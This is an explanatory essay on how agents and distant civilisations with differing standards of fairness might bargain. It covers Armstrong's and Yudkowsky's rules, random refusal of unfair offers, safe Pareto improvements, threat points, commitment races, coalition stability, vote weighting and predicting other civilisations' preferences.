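The main objection to Armstrong's rule is that it gives neither side a reason to be generous. Your payoff depends entirely on what the other agent thinks you deserve, so you lose nothing by deciding that it deserves very little. One commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is best for themselves and break ties by choosing what is worst for the other side. Pirates are rational under standard game theory, which doesn't specify how to break ties. Under Armstrong's rule, a pirate could hold every partner to the lowest payoff the partner would accept. An agent that took even slight pleasure in others' losses would do the same. Another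 commenter pointed out that agents could also threaten to adopt a harsher idea of fairness, which would not reduce their own payoffs.

One reply was that every system is open to this sort of pressure. Even if a coin toss decided which agent would become dictator, each agent could promise to be a kinder dictator in return for the same promise.

A more helpful reply treats Armstrong's rule as a special case of Yudkowsky's, in which the penalty for disagreement is zero. A larger penalty gives others a stronger incentive to accept your standard but wastes more when agents honestly disagree. Since even a tiny penalty deters a pirate, agents could get very close to Armstrong's outcome. One commenter called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation and expected highly intelligent agents with full access to each other's code to reduce their penalties towards zero.

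However, a penalty large enough to deter pirates may be too small to deter opportunists. In the population above, demanding 14 gains 2 units from each pliable agent. A penalty of just over 0.02 makes this demand unprofitable if 1 per cent of agents are pliable, but the penalty must be more than 0.22 if 10 per cent are. How much agents must waste on honest disagreements therefore depends on how many others are pliable, and a civilisation with no experience of its neighbours could only guess that number.

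### Refusing unfair offers at random

Sometimes an agent can only accept an offer or refuse it, with no slightly worse deal to fall back on. Another comment on the 2013 post suggested accepting such offers some of the time. Suppose a refusal leaves each agent with 8. If you think (12, 12) is fair and the other agent offers (11, 13), you accept with 80 per cent probability. The other agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as if it had agreed with you, and you expect 10.4.

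| Your response to an agent that thinks (11, 13) is fair | You | Other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept its terms | 11 | 13 |
| Refuse any deal | 8 | 8 |
| Accept a deal that is worse for both | 10 | 11 |
| Each gets what the other thinks it deserves | 11 | 12 |
| Accept its terms 80 per cent of the time | 10.4 | 12 |

*How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (Samin, 2024) sets out a refined version that Yudkowsky later included in a work of fiction. In an ultimatum game over $10, suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer offers $4. The proposer would keep $6, so the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than $5, so it would do better by offering $5. The responder can expect about $3.33, compared with nothing if it always refused unfair offers. The responder accepts even a $1 offer with a probability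 just below 5/9.

"Just below" matters because at exactly 5/6 the proposer would do equally well with either offer. Samin says the 2013 comment missed this, although a reply in the same thread suggested leaving the other agent with slightly less than its fair share.

A proposer can also use this method. If a responder will accept nothing below $6, a proposer who believes in an equal split can offer $6 with a probability just below 5/6, and otherwise make an offer that the responder will refuse. Random refusal doesn't favour any particular standard of fairness, since a responder who considered $6 its fair share could use it to discourage offers of $5.

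The method is harder to use when the proposer can make further offers. Commenters on Samin's post pointed out that a proposer could start with $1 and raise the offer a little after each refusal, giving the responder many chances to accept a bad deal. Accepting only a fair offer after the first refusal doesn't solve the problem, because a proposer who first asks for $9, succeeds about half the time and otherwise offers an equal split can expect about $7. Samin suggests rejecting the opening offer, explaining the policy and randomising only whether to accept the final offer. One commenter objected that people sometimes improve an offer for good reasons, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought. The responder often cannot tell this from a bargaining tactic, and nobody in the discussion found a rule that allowed honest second offers without encouraging dishonest ones.

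To decide how often to refuse, the responder also needs to know how much the proposer would gain if the offer were accepted. In the ultimatum game this is the rest of the money, but Alder would need to know how much Birch values telescopes. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all. If strangers followed that advice for every offer they thought unfair, they would often lose the whole gain from cooperating.

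Agents might learn from repeated refusals what others consider fair. In Yudkowsky's story, children who play this game converge on a shared idea of fairness. A commenter worried that an agent willing to revise its standard after being refused would become exploitable again. The commenter also worried that agents who never revised theirs might waste nearly everything in complicated real negotiations. Samin replied that adults dealing with aliens probably should not revise their idea of fairness, and certainly not towards an unequal one. If so, random refusal limits the damage from disagreement between civilisations but does little to bring their standards closer.

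### When the other side cannot see the penalty

A penalty changes behaviour only if the other side expects it. Yudkowsky's agents can read each other's code, so each knows what penalty a self-serving standard would bring. Alder and Birch may not be able to do this, in which case resisting exploitation can do more harm than good.

Suppose that each again splits the gain equally in the units that favour itself, so that both help at half capacity and get 1.

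Alder's standard would have given Alder 2.5 and Birch 0.5, so by that standard Birch has now exploited Alder. Birch has the same complaint about Alder. For neither to be exploited by its own standard, both would have to cut their help to a quarter of their capacity. Each would then get 0.5, which is what the other thinks it deserves. Both would give up half their gains to discourage a partner who may never know about the cut.

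The sacrifice could still make sense in acausal trade. If Birch models Alder in enough detail to predict the penalty, Birch has a reason to choose a less self-serving standard. In simpler forms of ECL, Alder reducing its help would only be evidence that similar agents were reducing theirs. Agents in these simpler cases have a different reason to be fair, because, like Dennis in Oesterheld's example, they cannot expect to be the only ones who bend the rule.

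### Turning the idea into programs

Researchers have tried to turn Yudkowsky's informal proposal into procedures that programs could follow. In one approach, modal bargaining agents read each other's code and look for proofs about what the other will do. A simple agent of this kind cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates, and otherwise plays the Nash equilibrium. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, allows two such agents to find these proofs even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

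In bargaining, each agent considers a deal acceptable if it gives the other side no more than the agent thinks that side deserves. When both agents have self-serving standards, Armstrong's rule selects the best deal acceptable to both. The agents go through possible deals in a fixed order, using a stronger proof system at each step, until they can prove that they will both choose the same deal.

The agents therefore need to start with the same list in the same order. If one agent checks a deal at the third step and the other checks it at the fifth, they can fail to agree on it even though both would accept it. The method lets agents with different standards of fairness reach a deal, but they still need a focal point for how to search.

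The same rule extends to any number of agents, with each getting the smallest amount that any of the others thinks it deserves. This works badly on a galactic scale. In a bargain among a thousand civilisations, Alder's payoff would depend on whichever of the other 999 thought Alder deserved the least. The more parties there are, the more likely it is that at least one holds an extreme view.

Garrabrant, with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, developed another approach using cooperative oracles. These build on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let programs predict one another without contradiction. More than one set of predictions can be consistent, and a cooperative oracle selects one whose outcome is Pareto optimal among the consistent sets.

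*Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a post from the same series, formalises Yudkowsky's idea by giving every player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. Each player must have at least one response it regards as fair to any combination of the others' actions, and these responses must vary continuously with those actions. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to every player's fair set. If there are several, the procedure picks one where switching to another of them would not help any player without hurting someone else.

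In one of the post's examples, two players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each gets 1 if both always cooperate, but each thinks it should have to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always does. That would give itself 1.1, or 10 per cent more, and the other 0.8. Each will therefore allow the other 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. When both players follow this rule, each gets about 0.77, which is 23 per cent less than if both always cooperated.

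In another example, the first player objects only to getting less than the second, and the second is content to cooperate whatever happens. Every outcome in which the second player cooperates is fair to both and Pareto optimal, even the one where the first player gives nothing in return. The procedure doesn't determine which of these outcomes to choose. It can stop an agent from accepting less than it considers fair, but only if the agent already has a standard of fairness. In the post, a player may also consider it perfectly fair to exploit others.

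### Improving on failure without agreeing on fairness

More recently, researchers have looked for ways to limit the harm from disagreement without deciding who is right. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2021. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two states on the verge of war over territory could hold a lottery instead, with each state's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the destruction without having to agree on who deserved the territory.

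In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when self-interested agents would choose to bargain in this way. In one of their examples, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting, and the three available slots give their employers payoffs of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, both employers get 0. If each assistant is confident that the other will give way, both insist on their favourite slot and there is no meeting.

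DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage, called renegotiation. Each program first works out what would happen if every program followed its original plan. If the result would be wasteful and all the programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep to their original plans. In this example, the assistants could agree in advance to use the third slot whenever they would otherwise clash. They don't have to decide whether the first or second slot is fairer, and neither has to soften its original demand.

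DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will want a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the scheduling example this is 1 for each player. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton write in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that Yudkowsky's procedure from the 2013 discussion offers the same guarantee if everyone uses it, but that he did not prove each player would want to use it. Armstrong's rule also meets the guarantee, because what the other side thinks you deserve is your payoff in some efficient outcome, which can't be less than your lowest payoff in any efficient outcome.

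The players must know one another's payoffs and possible strategies, make their commitments independently and be able to verify one another's. They must also believe that nobody will bargain harder against them because they are willing to renegotiate. Advanced AI systems with access to each other's code might meet these conditions, but civilisations that cannot communicate would have trouble with most of them.

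DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that renegotiation cannot guarantee anything more. A player that is confident enough that the other will give way may still expect to do best by holding out for its favourite outcome. The guarantee is worthless for Alder and Birch because one efficient outcome has Alder helping fully while Birch does nothing, which gives Alder −1, worse than no deal. In an ordinary division of money, each person's worst efficient outcome is getting nothing. The guarantee is useful when failing to agree would be worse than surrendering, as in a war, but it doesn't help agents whose only risk is missing out on trade.

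In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. DiGiovanni argues that safe Pareto improvements are unusually robust because agents do not first have to agree on a fair division, which even advanced AI systems might fail to do. For example, agents could agree to simulate a war if talks fail and to honour the result. He wants to test whether current AI models make commitments that would rule out such agreements later.

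The agenda also describes several unsolved problems. Agents might demand more if they know failure will be less harmful, so others might take part only if doing so did not lead to higher demands. DiGiovanni says one of the 2024 algorithms needs revision because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) find that even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that the group's very limited capacity is holding back the work, so progress may be slow.

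Agents can also disagree about which improvement to adopt. One state might want a lottery based on military strength while the other wants equal chances, and they could go to war because neither accepts the other's lottery. The 2024 solution uses a version of Yudkowsky's principle. Each agent offers a range of fallback outcomes, none of them better for the other side than if it had given in completely. The other side then has no reason to cause a clash to obtain the fallback. Because each agent offers a range, they can find a fallback in common without having chosen it beforehand.

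## What could make a common bargain fall apart?

Even if Alder, Birch and everyone else accept the Nash bargaining solution, they still have to agree on what each side gets without a deal, who is taking part, and how much each participant counts. If they answer these questions differently, they will expect different divisions, and some answers give a participant good reason to leave the bargain.

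### What happens without a deal

Until now, Alder and Birch's only alternative to cooperating has been to ignore each other. But suppose Birch could also burn the wild forests on its own worlds. Birch doesn't want to do this, but Alder would hate it. If Birch would burn the forests without a deal, Alder has more to gain from a deal, and the Nash solution can then give Birch a larger share.

In 1953, Nash made the choice of threat part of the game. As Treutlein explains, each party first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, knowing that the Nash solution will then divide the gains over the outcome of those threats. At the threat point, neither party could improve its final share by changing its threat.

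Treutlein gives an example in which letting threats set the disagreement point leaves one player worse off than if nobody had bargained. Two players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 2 and the other gets 5. The second player also has a destructive option, which gives it 2 and leaves the first with −3 at best. If the disagreement point is the Nash equilibrium of (3, 3), the Nash bargaining solution gives each player 4. If the second player instead threatens to use the destructive option, the disagreement point is (−3, 2) and the solution becomes (2.5, 4.75), which gives the first player less than the 3 it gets when neither cooperates.

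Treutlein proves that an outcome reached this way is still a dependency equilibrium, so agents in ECL could consistently believe in it, but he doubts that they should. The threat works only if the second player can commit to an action it would not want to carry out, and a rational agent should refuse to reward such a commitment. He thinks it plausible that threats matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody there makes an explicit threat. However, to say which demands are extortion, we need to know what would have happened by default, which the disagreement point was supposed to specify.

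### Taking the reward out of threats

Nash derived the threat point partly by assuming that losing options can never help a player. The same assumption supports the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduce in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. The coco value applies to two players who value money at a constant rate and can pay each other. Each gets half of the most they could earn together. Whoever would lose a contest in which each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible then pays the winner half of the winning margin.

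Suppose Bob can either act for himself, which earns him $40 and Alice nothing, or help Alice, which earns him $30 and her $50. Alice can only pay him. Together they can earn at most $80, and if each tried only to finish ahead of the other, Bob would lead by $40. The coco value gives each of them half of the $80, then moves half of Bob's lead from Alice to him, so Bob gets $60 and Alice gets $20. Now suppose Bob can also make Alice lose $1,000 at no cost to himself. His lead would grow to $1,040, so he would get $560 and Alice would lose $480.

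*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by a pseudonymous writer called Diffractor, objects that this rule would encourage everyone to invent terrible weapons, which they would never have to use. Diffractor blames the assumption that extra options cannot hurt. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If we add a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve sometimes. Even if it makes sense to give way to someone who has no choice, it doesn't follow that we should give way to someone who chose to be dangerous.

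Diffractor's first remedy is to start from a correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate using a shared random signal and nobody would gain by departing from their part. If hurting Alice cost Bob even a dollar, he would not do it in such an equilibrium, so the starting point would no longer include his threat. But a game can have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose one. One commenter thought the disagreement point should reflect what happens when talks fail, but acknowledged that nobody observes the conflicts they avoid. Another objection was that players would have reason to change their preferences before bargaining to move the equilibrium in their favour.

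In 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It is calculated as if the players committed themselves in a random order. Whoever goes first claims as much as possible, but has to leave the other player at least what that player could get by doing what is best for itself. Each player's value is the average over all the orders. In both orders for Alice and Bob, Alice pays Bob $10 to help her, which brings him up to the $40 he could have had anyway.

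| Rule | Bob cannot hurt Alice | Bob can cost Alice $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | Bob $60, Alice $20 | Bob $560, Alice −$480 |
| ROSE value | Bob $40, Alice $40 | Bob $40, Alice $40 |

The new option doesn't help Bob under the second rule, because his own best result is still $40.

One reader imagined a baker who has already made a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. Under the rule, the customer pays a cent for it, so an honest baker could never cover his costs. The reader suggested that the customer would have to promise a price before the baker made the loaf. As with Oesterheld's cake machine, the result depends on when the parties apply the rule.

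Diffractor also found that some threats still work. A player can gain by finding a way to ruin every response except surrender, although the gain depends on what the player gets from the surrender, not on how much damage the player could do. Another difficulty is that Alder and Birch have no money, and Diffractor's extension to games without money can give several answers to the same bargaining problem. Diffractor suggests a second round of bargaining to choose among these answers, which should narrow the dispute, but a reader pointed out that players could make threats in that round too.

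### Racing to commit

The driver without a steering wheel did nothing to deserve the advantage, but others might want to copy it by throwing their own steering wheels away. If Alder will respond sensibly to whatever Birch has already decided, Birch does best to commit first to a greedy demand. Alder can see this too, so both have a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before thinking about what they are committing to. If their demands are incompatible, both lose. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019.

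Agents who will never meet cannot use a clock to settle which of them decided first, so what matters is whether Alder fixes its demand before or after working out what Birch will do. Alder and Birch could each deliberately avoid thinking about the other until they had fixed their demands, so that any accurate model of either would show that no argument could change its demand.

A general rule against giving in to threats doesn't prevent this. In Chicken, each driver can see going straight as its normal course and the other's refusal to swerve as the threat. Both then follow the rule and crash. It is safer to commit to a way of responding, as Yudkowsky's agents do when they make sure the other side never gets more by making a greedier demand. If Birch expects this response, it gains nothing by committing early. But Birch might commit before it has thought far enough ahead to expect it.

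### When a smaller group can do better

In a bargain among three or more parties, some of them can leave and make their own deal. The core of a game is the set of outcomes where no group could guarantee all its members more by acting alone.

Adding a third civilisation, Cedar, could give Alder and Birch a reason to leave the common bargain. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 if they ignore one another. The first two, here Alder and Birch, are good at helping others, while the third, Cedar, is easy to help but has little to offer. The Nash solution gives Alder and Birch 4.33 each and Cedar 5.67, but Alder and Birch get 5 each if they help only each other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't solve this problem, because it also gives Cedar the largest gain.

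Lensberg showed that when some of the parties reopen a Nash bargain among themselves, with everyone else's payoffs held fixed, they always confirm it. That result doesn't apply here because Alder and Birch do better by letting Cedar's payoff fall.

In ECL, a civilisation can leave the common bargain without announcing it. Alder could decide to help only civilisations that are good at helping others, and treat its decision as evidence that they are doing the same. But each civilisation would have to guess which group the others had in mind. Treutlein expects this to make ECL even harder to put into practice.

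Whether a stable outcome exists depends on what the members of a group expect from everyone outside it. In another of Treutlein's examples, Alder and Birch each have their own project that benefits Cedar, and they also have a joint project that doesn't.

| What they do | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own project | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| All three cooperate | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Alder and Birch pursue their joint project | 8 | 8 | 5 |

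First suppose that anyone outside a group goes back to its own project, as in the Nash equilibrium. Cedar can then get 15 by itself, so it will reject anything less. Alder and Birch can each get 5 alone, and they will leave together if a deal gives each of them less than 8. A stable outcome must therefore give Cedar at least 15, one of the others at least 8 and the third at least 5. But if Cedar gets 15, Alder and Birch can get at most about 12.7 between them, which is less than the 13 they need, so the core is empty.

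Cedar's expectation is too optimistic, because Alder and Birch have no reason to go back to separate projects when they could work together. Treutlein therefore considers a more pessimistic assumption, in which members of a group expect each outsider to do whatever is worst for the group, as long as it is Pareto-optimal for that outsider or for some group the outsider might join. Under this assumption, outsiders may neglect the group's interests, but they won't waste their own resources to punish it. Treutlein proves that the core is then never empty if utilities are additively separable, meaning that each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from everyone. In the example, Cedar can now count on only 5, and the outcome (8, 8, 5) is stable.

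The theorem guarantees that a stable outcome exists, but not that everyone benefits from it. Cedar would have been three times better off if Alder and Birch had never cooperated. Treutlein sees this as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, since sometimes no stable outcome gives everyone as much as they would get in that equilibrium. The theorem also assumes additively separable utility, which rules out a civilisation that cares about average happiness across the universe, or one that values each forest less the more forests exist elsewhere.

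Treutlein suggests a new disagreement point, at which each party gets the most it could secure alone against the responses he allows. He says this guarantees stability, but it fails in his own first example. Each party there can still secure exactly 3, so the Nash solution gives Alder and Birch 4.33 each, as before, and they would still rather leave. Starting from an outcome already in the core does work, because the Nash solution never gives anyone less than the disagreement point. But the core can contain many outcomes, so the parties would need another focal point to choose among them.

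### When you aren't sure who else exists

Alder has never observed Birch. It can only guess how common civilisations like Birch are, and the one civilisation it knows well wants forests.

In Treutlein's model, there are so many agents that what one of them does in its own region hardly affects its expected utility. Suppose a proposed deal has every kind of agent help the others. One agent, Alder, multiplies what it would gain from each other kind's help by the share of agents it believes are of that kind, and adds up the results. The deal benefits Alder if this total is larger than what it loses when its own kind helps others, multiplied by the share of agents it believes are of its own kind.

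Suppose Alder believes that a fraction *q* of civilisations want telescopes and the rest want forests. With the original game's cost of 1 and benefit of 3, full help on both sides benefits Alder if 3*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* must be above one quarter.

A deal can still work when one kind is rare. Suppose both kinds believe that 90 per cent of civilisations want forests. The forest civilisations could help at a tenth of their capacity and the telescope civilisations at full capacity. An average forest civilisation would then expect to gain 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and an average telescope civilisation 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.17. But if each kind believes that it makes up 90 per cent itself, no deal can look beneficial to both. Alder would accept only if Birch's kind helped at more than three times the level of Alder's kind, and Birch would insist on the reverse.

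Diminishing returns make trade easier, as in the fifteen-unit example, but how much easier depends on how quickly they diminish. Treutlein examines a symmetric case in which each kind divides its resources between its own goals and the other's, and each believes a fraction *q* of agents belong to the other kind.

He first assumes that the value produced is the square root of the resources spent. Under the Nash solution, each kind then spends a fraction *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) of its resources on the other. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2017 that doubt reduces the gains from such a trade in two ways, which he called the "double decrease". Birch produces little for forest civilisations because it thinks they are rare, and Alder expects few civilisations like Birch to provide even that little because it thinks those are rare too. When *q* is small and falls by half, each effect roughly halves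 the benefit, which leaves about a quarter.

With logarithmic returns, the first resources spent matter far more than later ones. Each kind now spends a fraction *q* of its resources on the other. If each agent has a billion units and *q* is one tenth, Birch spends 100 million units on forests and produces 89 per cent of the value that spending all billion would produce. Doubt about the other kind's existence still lowers the gains, but the small size of each contribution hardly does.

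Treutlein's formulas give the following gains, as a percentage of what each kind could expect without trading:

| Believed share of the other kind | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Treutlein connects the logarithmic case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where making a deal at all matters much more than getting a larger share of it. If real values are like this, civilisations could worry less about which division they choose. With square-root returns, however, a civilisation that gives its partners only a 1 per cent share of the population can expect almost nothing from trade, so even a little effort spent working out the terms could outweigh the gain.

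### Who counts, and for how much?

Treutlein's players with identical values got a larger share when they counted as separate parties. Similarly, suppose Alder consists of two like-minded worlds and Birch of one. An equal split gives Alder 1/2 if it counts as one party, but 2/3 if each world counts as a party. Alder could then raise its share to 4/5 by claiming that each of its worlds is two parties.

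*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) lists several ways to distribute votes at the largest scale. Each person, each country or each civilisation could have a vote. Votes could also depend on free energy (the energy available to do useful work) or on computing operations. Civilisations might have more votes if they arose earlier, are more powerful, or have certain kinds of preferences.

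These rules can give very different results even when every vote counts equally. Suppose Alder has 9 billion people in 2 countries, while Birch has 1 billion people in 8 countries and three times Alder's free energy.

| Who or what gets one vote | Alder's share | Birch's share |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | 90% | 10% |
| Each civilisation | 50% | 50% |
| Each joule of free energy | 25% | 75% |
| Each country | 20% | 80% |

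Some of these rules are easy to exploit. A civilisation can create countries by redrawing its borders. It may also be able to create people, since Bostrom expects that very advanced civilisations could run vast numbers of simulations of humanlike histories. If simulated people could vote, whoever had the most computers could outvote everyone else. Counting energy avoids this, because dividing a civilisation in two doesn't give it more energy. But it favours civilisations that are already rich, and a poor civilisation with a large population could reasonably object.

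Bostrom doesn't choose between these rules. He argues that no civilisation should insist on the rule it finds fairest regardless of what others have settled on. He suggests that the norms others settle on might reflect preferences weighted by resources or power, or some more indirect summary of shared ideals. This would be a good reason for modesty if Alder could find out what the others had chosen, but until then it has to guess.

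An infinite universe makes counting harder still. Bostrom notes that if our universe is flat or open, looks much the same everywhere and has no unusual overall shape, it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. If infinitely many want forests and infinitely many want telescopes, we could match them one to one and conclude that each group deserves half. But we could also match two forest civilisations to every telescope civilisation without running out of either, which suggests that the forest group deserves 2/3 and the telescope group 1/3.

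The natural reply is to count the civilisations within a certain distance, increase that distance, and see whether the proportions settle down. In a universe that looks much the same everywhere, they probably would, and observers in different places would get the same answer. How to handle other kinds of infinity is less clear. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, reality has many branches, and Bostrom says that those with a low weight in the theory should perhaps count for less. An agent would then have to decide whether to count all civilisations equally or weight them by branch.

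Treutlein's model is finite, but he thinks it plausible that his conclusions would still hold given a solution to the ethical problems of infinity. He worries more that values might vary continuously, with no clear boundaries between kinds of agents. Grouping similar values together might approximately recover his model, but how the bargain divides the gains could then depend on where we draw the boundaries.

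### Do the strong have reason to share with the weak?

Every weighting gives something to civilisations that couldn't retaliate if they were left out. The Nash solution protects a weak party that has something to trade, but a strong neighbour might be able to take it by force. And if the weak party has nothing the strong one wants, the strong one has no reason to bargain.

Bostrom gives moral reasons for restraint. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. Such reasons will persuade a civilisation that already cares about others' wishes, but a universal focal point would also have to appeal to civilisations that don't.

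Supporters of cooperation with the weak also offer a selfish reason. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, so a civilisation that dominates its neighbourhood can't rule out an older, stronger one elsewhere. If strong civilisations everywhere reason similarly, one that shares with weaker civilisations has evidence that stronger ones would share with it. Suppose that sharing takes 1 unit from the strong side and gives the weak side 10. A civilisation that puts its chance of being the weak side in such a relationship at *w* should favour a general policy of sharing if 10*w* is greater than 1 − *w*, which means *w* is above one in eleven.

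Bostrom thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since we would much rather be certain of having one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A strong civilisation with such values would lose little by leaving its neighbours a few stars. One that always wanted more would lose more, and Bostrom suggests that misaligned AI systems might be like this.

Critics doubt that sharing would become the general policy. If one civilisation uses resources to accommodate its weaker neighbours and another seizes everything it can reach, it isn't obvious which would be stronger when they met. Supporters reply that generous civilisations could pool their resources, give the weak only small protected regions and concentrate on defence until they were safe. It is also unclear whether the development that lets a civilisation spread between the stars would produce minds that find the argument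 for sharing convincing.

The selfish argument also weakens as a civilisation learns more. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following moral norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may no longer have. In the example above, a civilisation that discovers it is the strongest anywhere has a *w* of zero, so it loses 1 unit by sharing and gains nothing. It would still share if it followed the policy it would have chosen before it knew, as Oesterheld's updateless participant does. If it doesn't follow that policy, weaker civilisations can rely on it to share only while it is unsure of its own strength.

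## Could civilisations with no shared history find the same answer?

Alder and Birch have no common ancestor, language or law, and neither can look up what the other has decided about fairness. If they settle on the same division, it will be because each reached it by reasoning. Whether they can do this depends partly on whether careful reasoners discover what is fair or each group just comes to agree on something.

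### Three strangers and a pie

*The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents this dispute as a dialogue between three people who find a blueberry pie in a forest. Yancy proposes a third each. Zaire is hungry and proposes taking half, with a quarter for each of the others. Xannon also likes thirds, but wants to settle the disagreement itself fairly by giving everyone's opinion equal weight. Averaging the three proposals gives Zaire 14/36 of the pie and the others 11/36 each.

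Zaire and Yancy both object to averaging. Zaire asks why a theory that Zaire considers a hundred times better should get no more weight than each of the others. Yancy complains that averaging rewards Zaire for being selfish. A reader of the dialogue noticed that Zaire could wait until the other two had asked for thirds and then claim the whole pie, which would raise Zaire's average to 5/9. If Xannon and Yancy each asked for half, as Zaire originally did, everyone would get a third.

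Yancy also thinks Xannon's method never ends, because people who need a fair procedure to settle what is fair can disagree about the procedure, and then about how to settle that disagreement. Some possible mind will reject any foundation they choose. Yancy instead holds that fairness is symmetry, whether or not anyone agrees. If everybody in a society believed that men should get twice as much pie as women, dividing it that way would still be unfair, even if nobody objected. Zaire, who still wants half the pie, replies that if "fair" just means "equal", Yancy should say "equal".

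In a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky sides with Yancy and says without hesitation that a third each is fair. One response was that Yancy has a clear concept of dividing by weight, Zaire has an equally clear concept of dividing by desire, and nothing makes Yancy's the true meaning of "fair".

Coordination may not require them to settle this. Zaire doesn't have to believe that a third each is fair, as long as Zaire can predict that Yancy will propose it. An alien with no interest in fairness could notice that an equal split is the only division of the whole pie that stays the same however we swap the three names.

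But this depends on how the situation is described. Readers suggested that Zaire could split into two people, collect a quarter of the pie for each and then merge, or could claim a share for a dog. Another reader asked what would be fair if one of the three had been poisoned and the pie were the antidote. Alder and Birch have a further problem because their gains, unlike a pie, have no common unit.

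### Predicting what other civilisations prefer

In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Richard Ngo suggests that an advanced civilisation could try to predict what others have concluded. He calls the science it would need "psychohistory", after the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. He thinks it might be possible because a few principles often explain a great deal, even in evolution and economics, where many agents interact. A civilisation spread over many galaxies might also consist of fairly independent parts, so understanding the parts would explain much about the whole. At first the civilisation would have only its own history as data, but it could later test its theories by running simulations and studying any aliens it met.

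Psychohistorians would sort civilisations into clusters, mainly by their values and whether they are able and willing to cooperate at a distance. Ngo's toy example has only two kinds of civilisation. One cares about happiness above all, and many of its people live in virtual worlds they believe are real. The other cares about truth, and many of its people lead austere, unhappy lives trying to understand the universe. Each could do a lot for the other's values while sacrificing little of its own. Ngo expects the best partners to be moderately different from us, since civilisations very similar to ours already do most of what we would ask, and very alien ones may be too hard to trade with.

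Ngo suggests that perhaps only a few bargaining solutions for dividing the gains have good theoretical properties, and names Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. A civilisation could work out what each solution requires of it, then carry out those actions in proportion to how many civilisations it expects to prefer each solution.

We can apply this to the lopsided version of Alder and Birch's problem, where Birch's forests are worth 9 to Alder rather than 3. Alder helps fully under both solutions. Birch helps fully under the Nash solution, but at five sixths of its capacity under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side three quarters of the most it could gain. If Birch predicts that 70 per cent of civilisations prefer Nash and 30 per cent prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky, it helps at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.95 of its capacity.

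| What Birch acts on | Birch's help | Alder's utility | Birch's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash only | 100% | 8 | 2 |
| 70% Nash, 30% Kalai–Smorodinsky | 95% | 7.55 | 2.05 |
| 30% Nash, 70% Kalai–Smorodinsky | 88% | 6.95 | 2.12 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky only | 83% | 6.5 | 2.17 |

Hedging reduces the loss from a wrong prediction. Suppose Alder expects Birch to use the 70–30 mixture, but Birch has made a different prediction and uses 30–70. Alder gets 0.6 less than it expected. If each had backed only the rule it thought more popular, Alder would have got 1.5 less.

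It is debatable whether this is still a single focal point. Everyone follows the same instruction, to mix the rules according to their support, so civilisations would no longer need to find the same division obvious. But the instruction gives a definite division only if they agree on which rules to include and how much support each one has. Ngo acknowledges that his proposal requires other civilisations to have a roughly similar "map" of which civilisations exist. They would also need to agree on how much weight to give each region of reality. Ngo thinks quantum physics supplies these weights within a quantum multiverse, but that comparing different types of multiverse may require arbitrary choices.

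The proposal also resembles Xannon's, with civilisations in place of people, and shares some of its weaknesses. Ngo expects many civilisations to make themselves easy to predict, because the clusters that simple theories identify will benefit most from trade. If so, a large cluster that predictably followed a self-serving rule could pull the mixture towards that rule. Admitting only rules with good theoretical properties would exclude Zaire's rule, but supporters of the normalised sum could argue that theirs qualifies, and including it might change the result.

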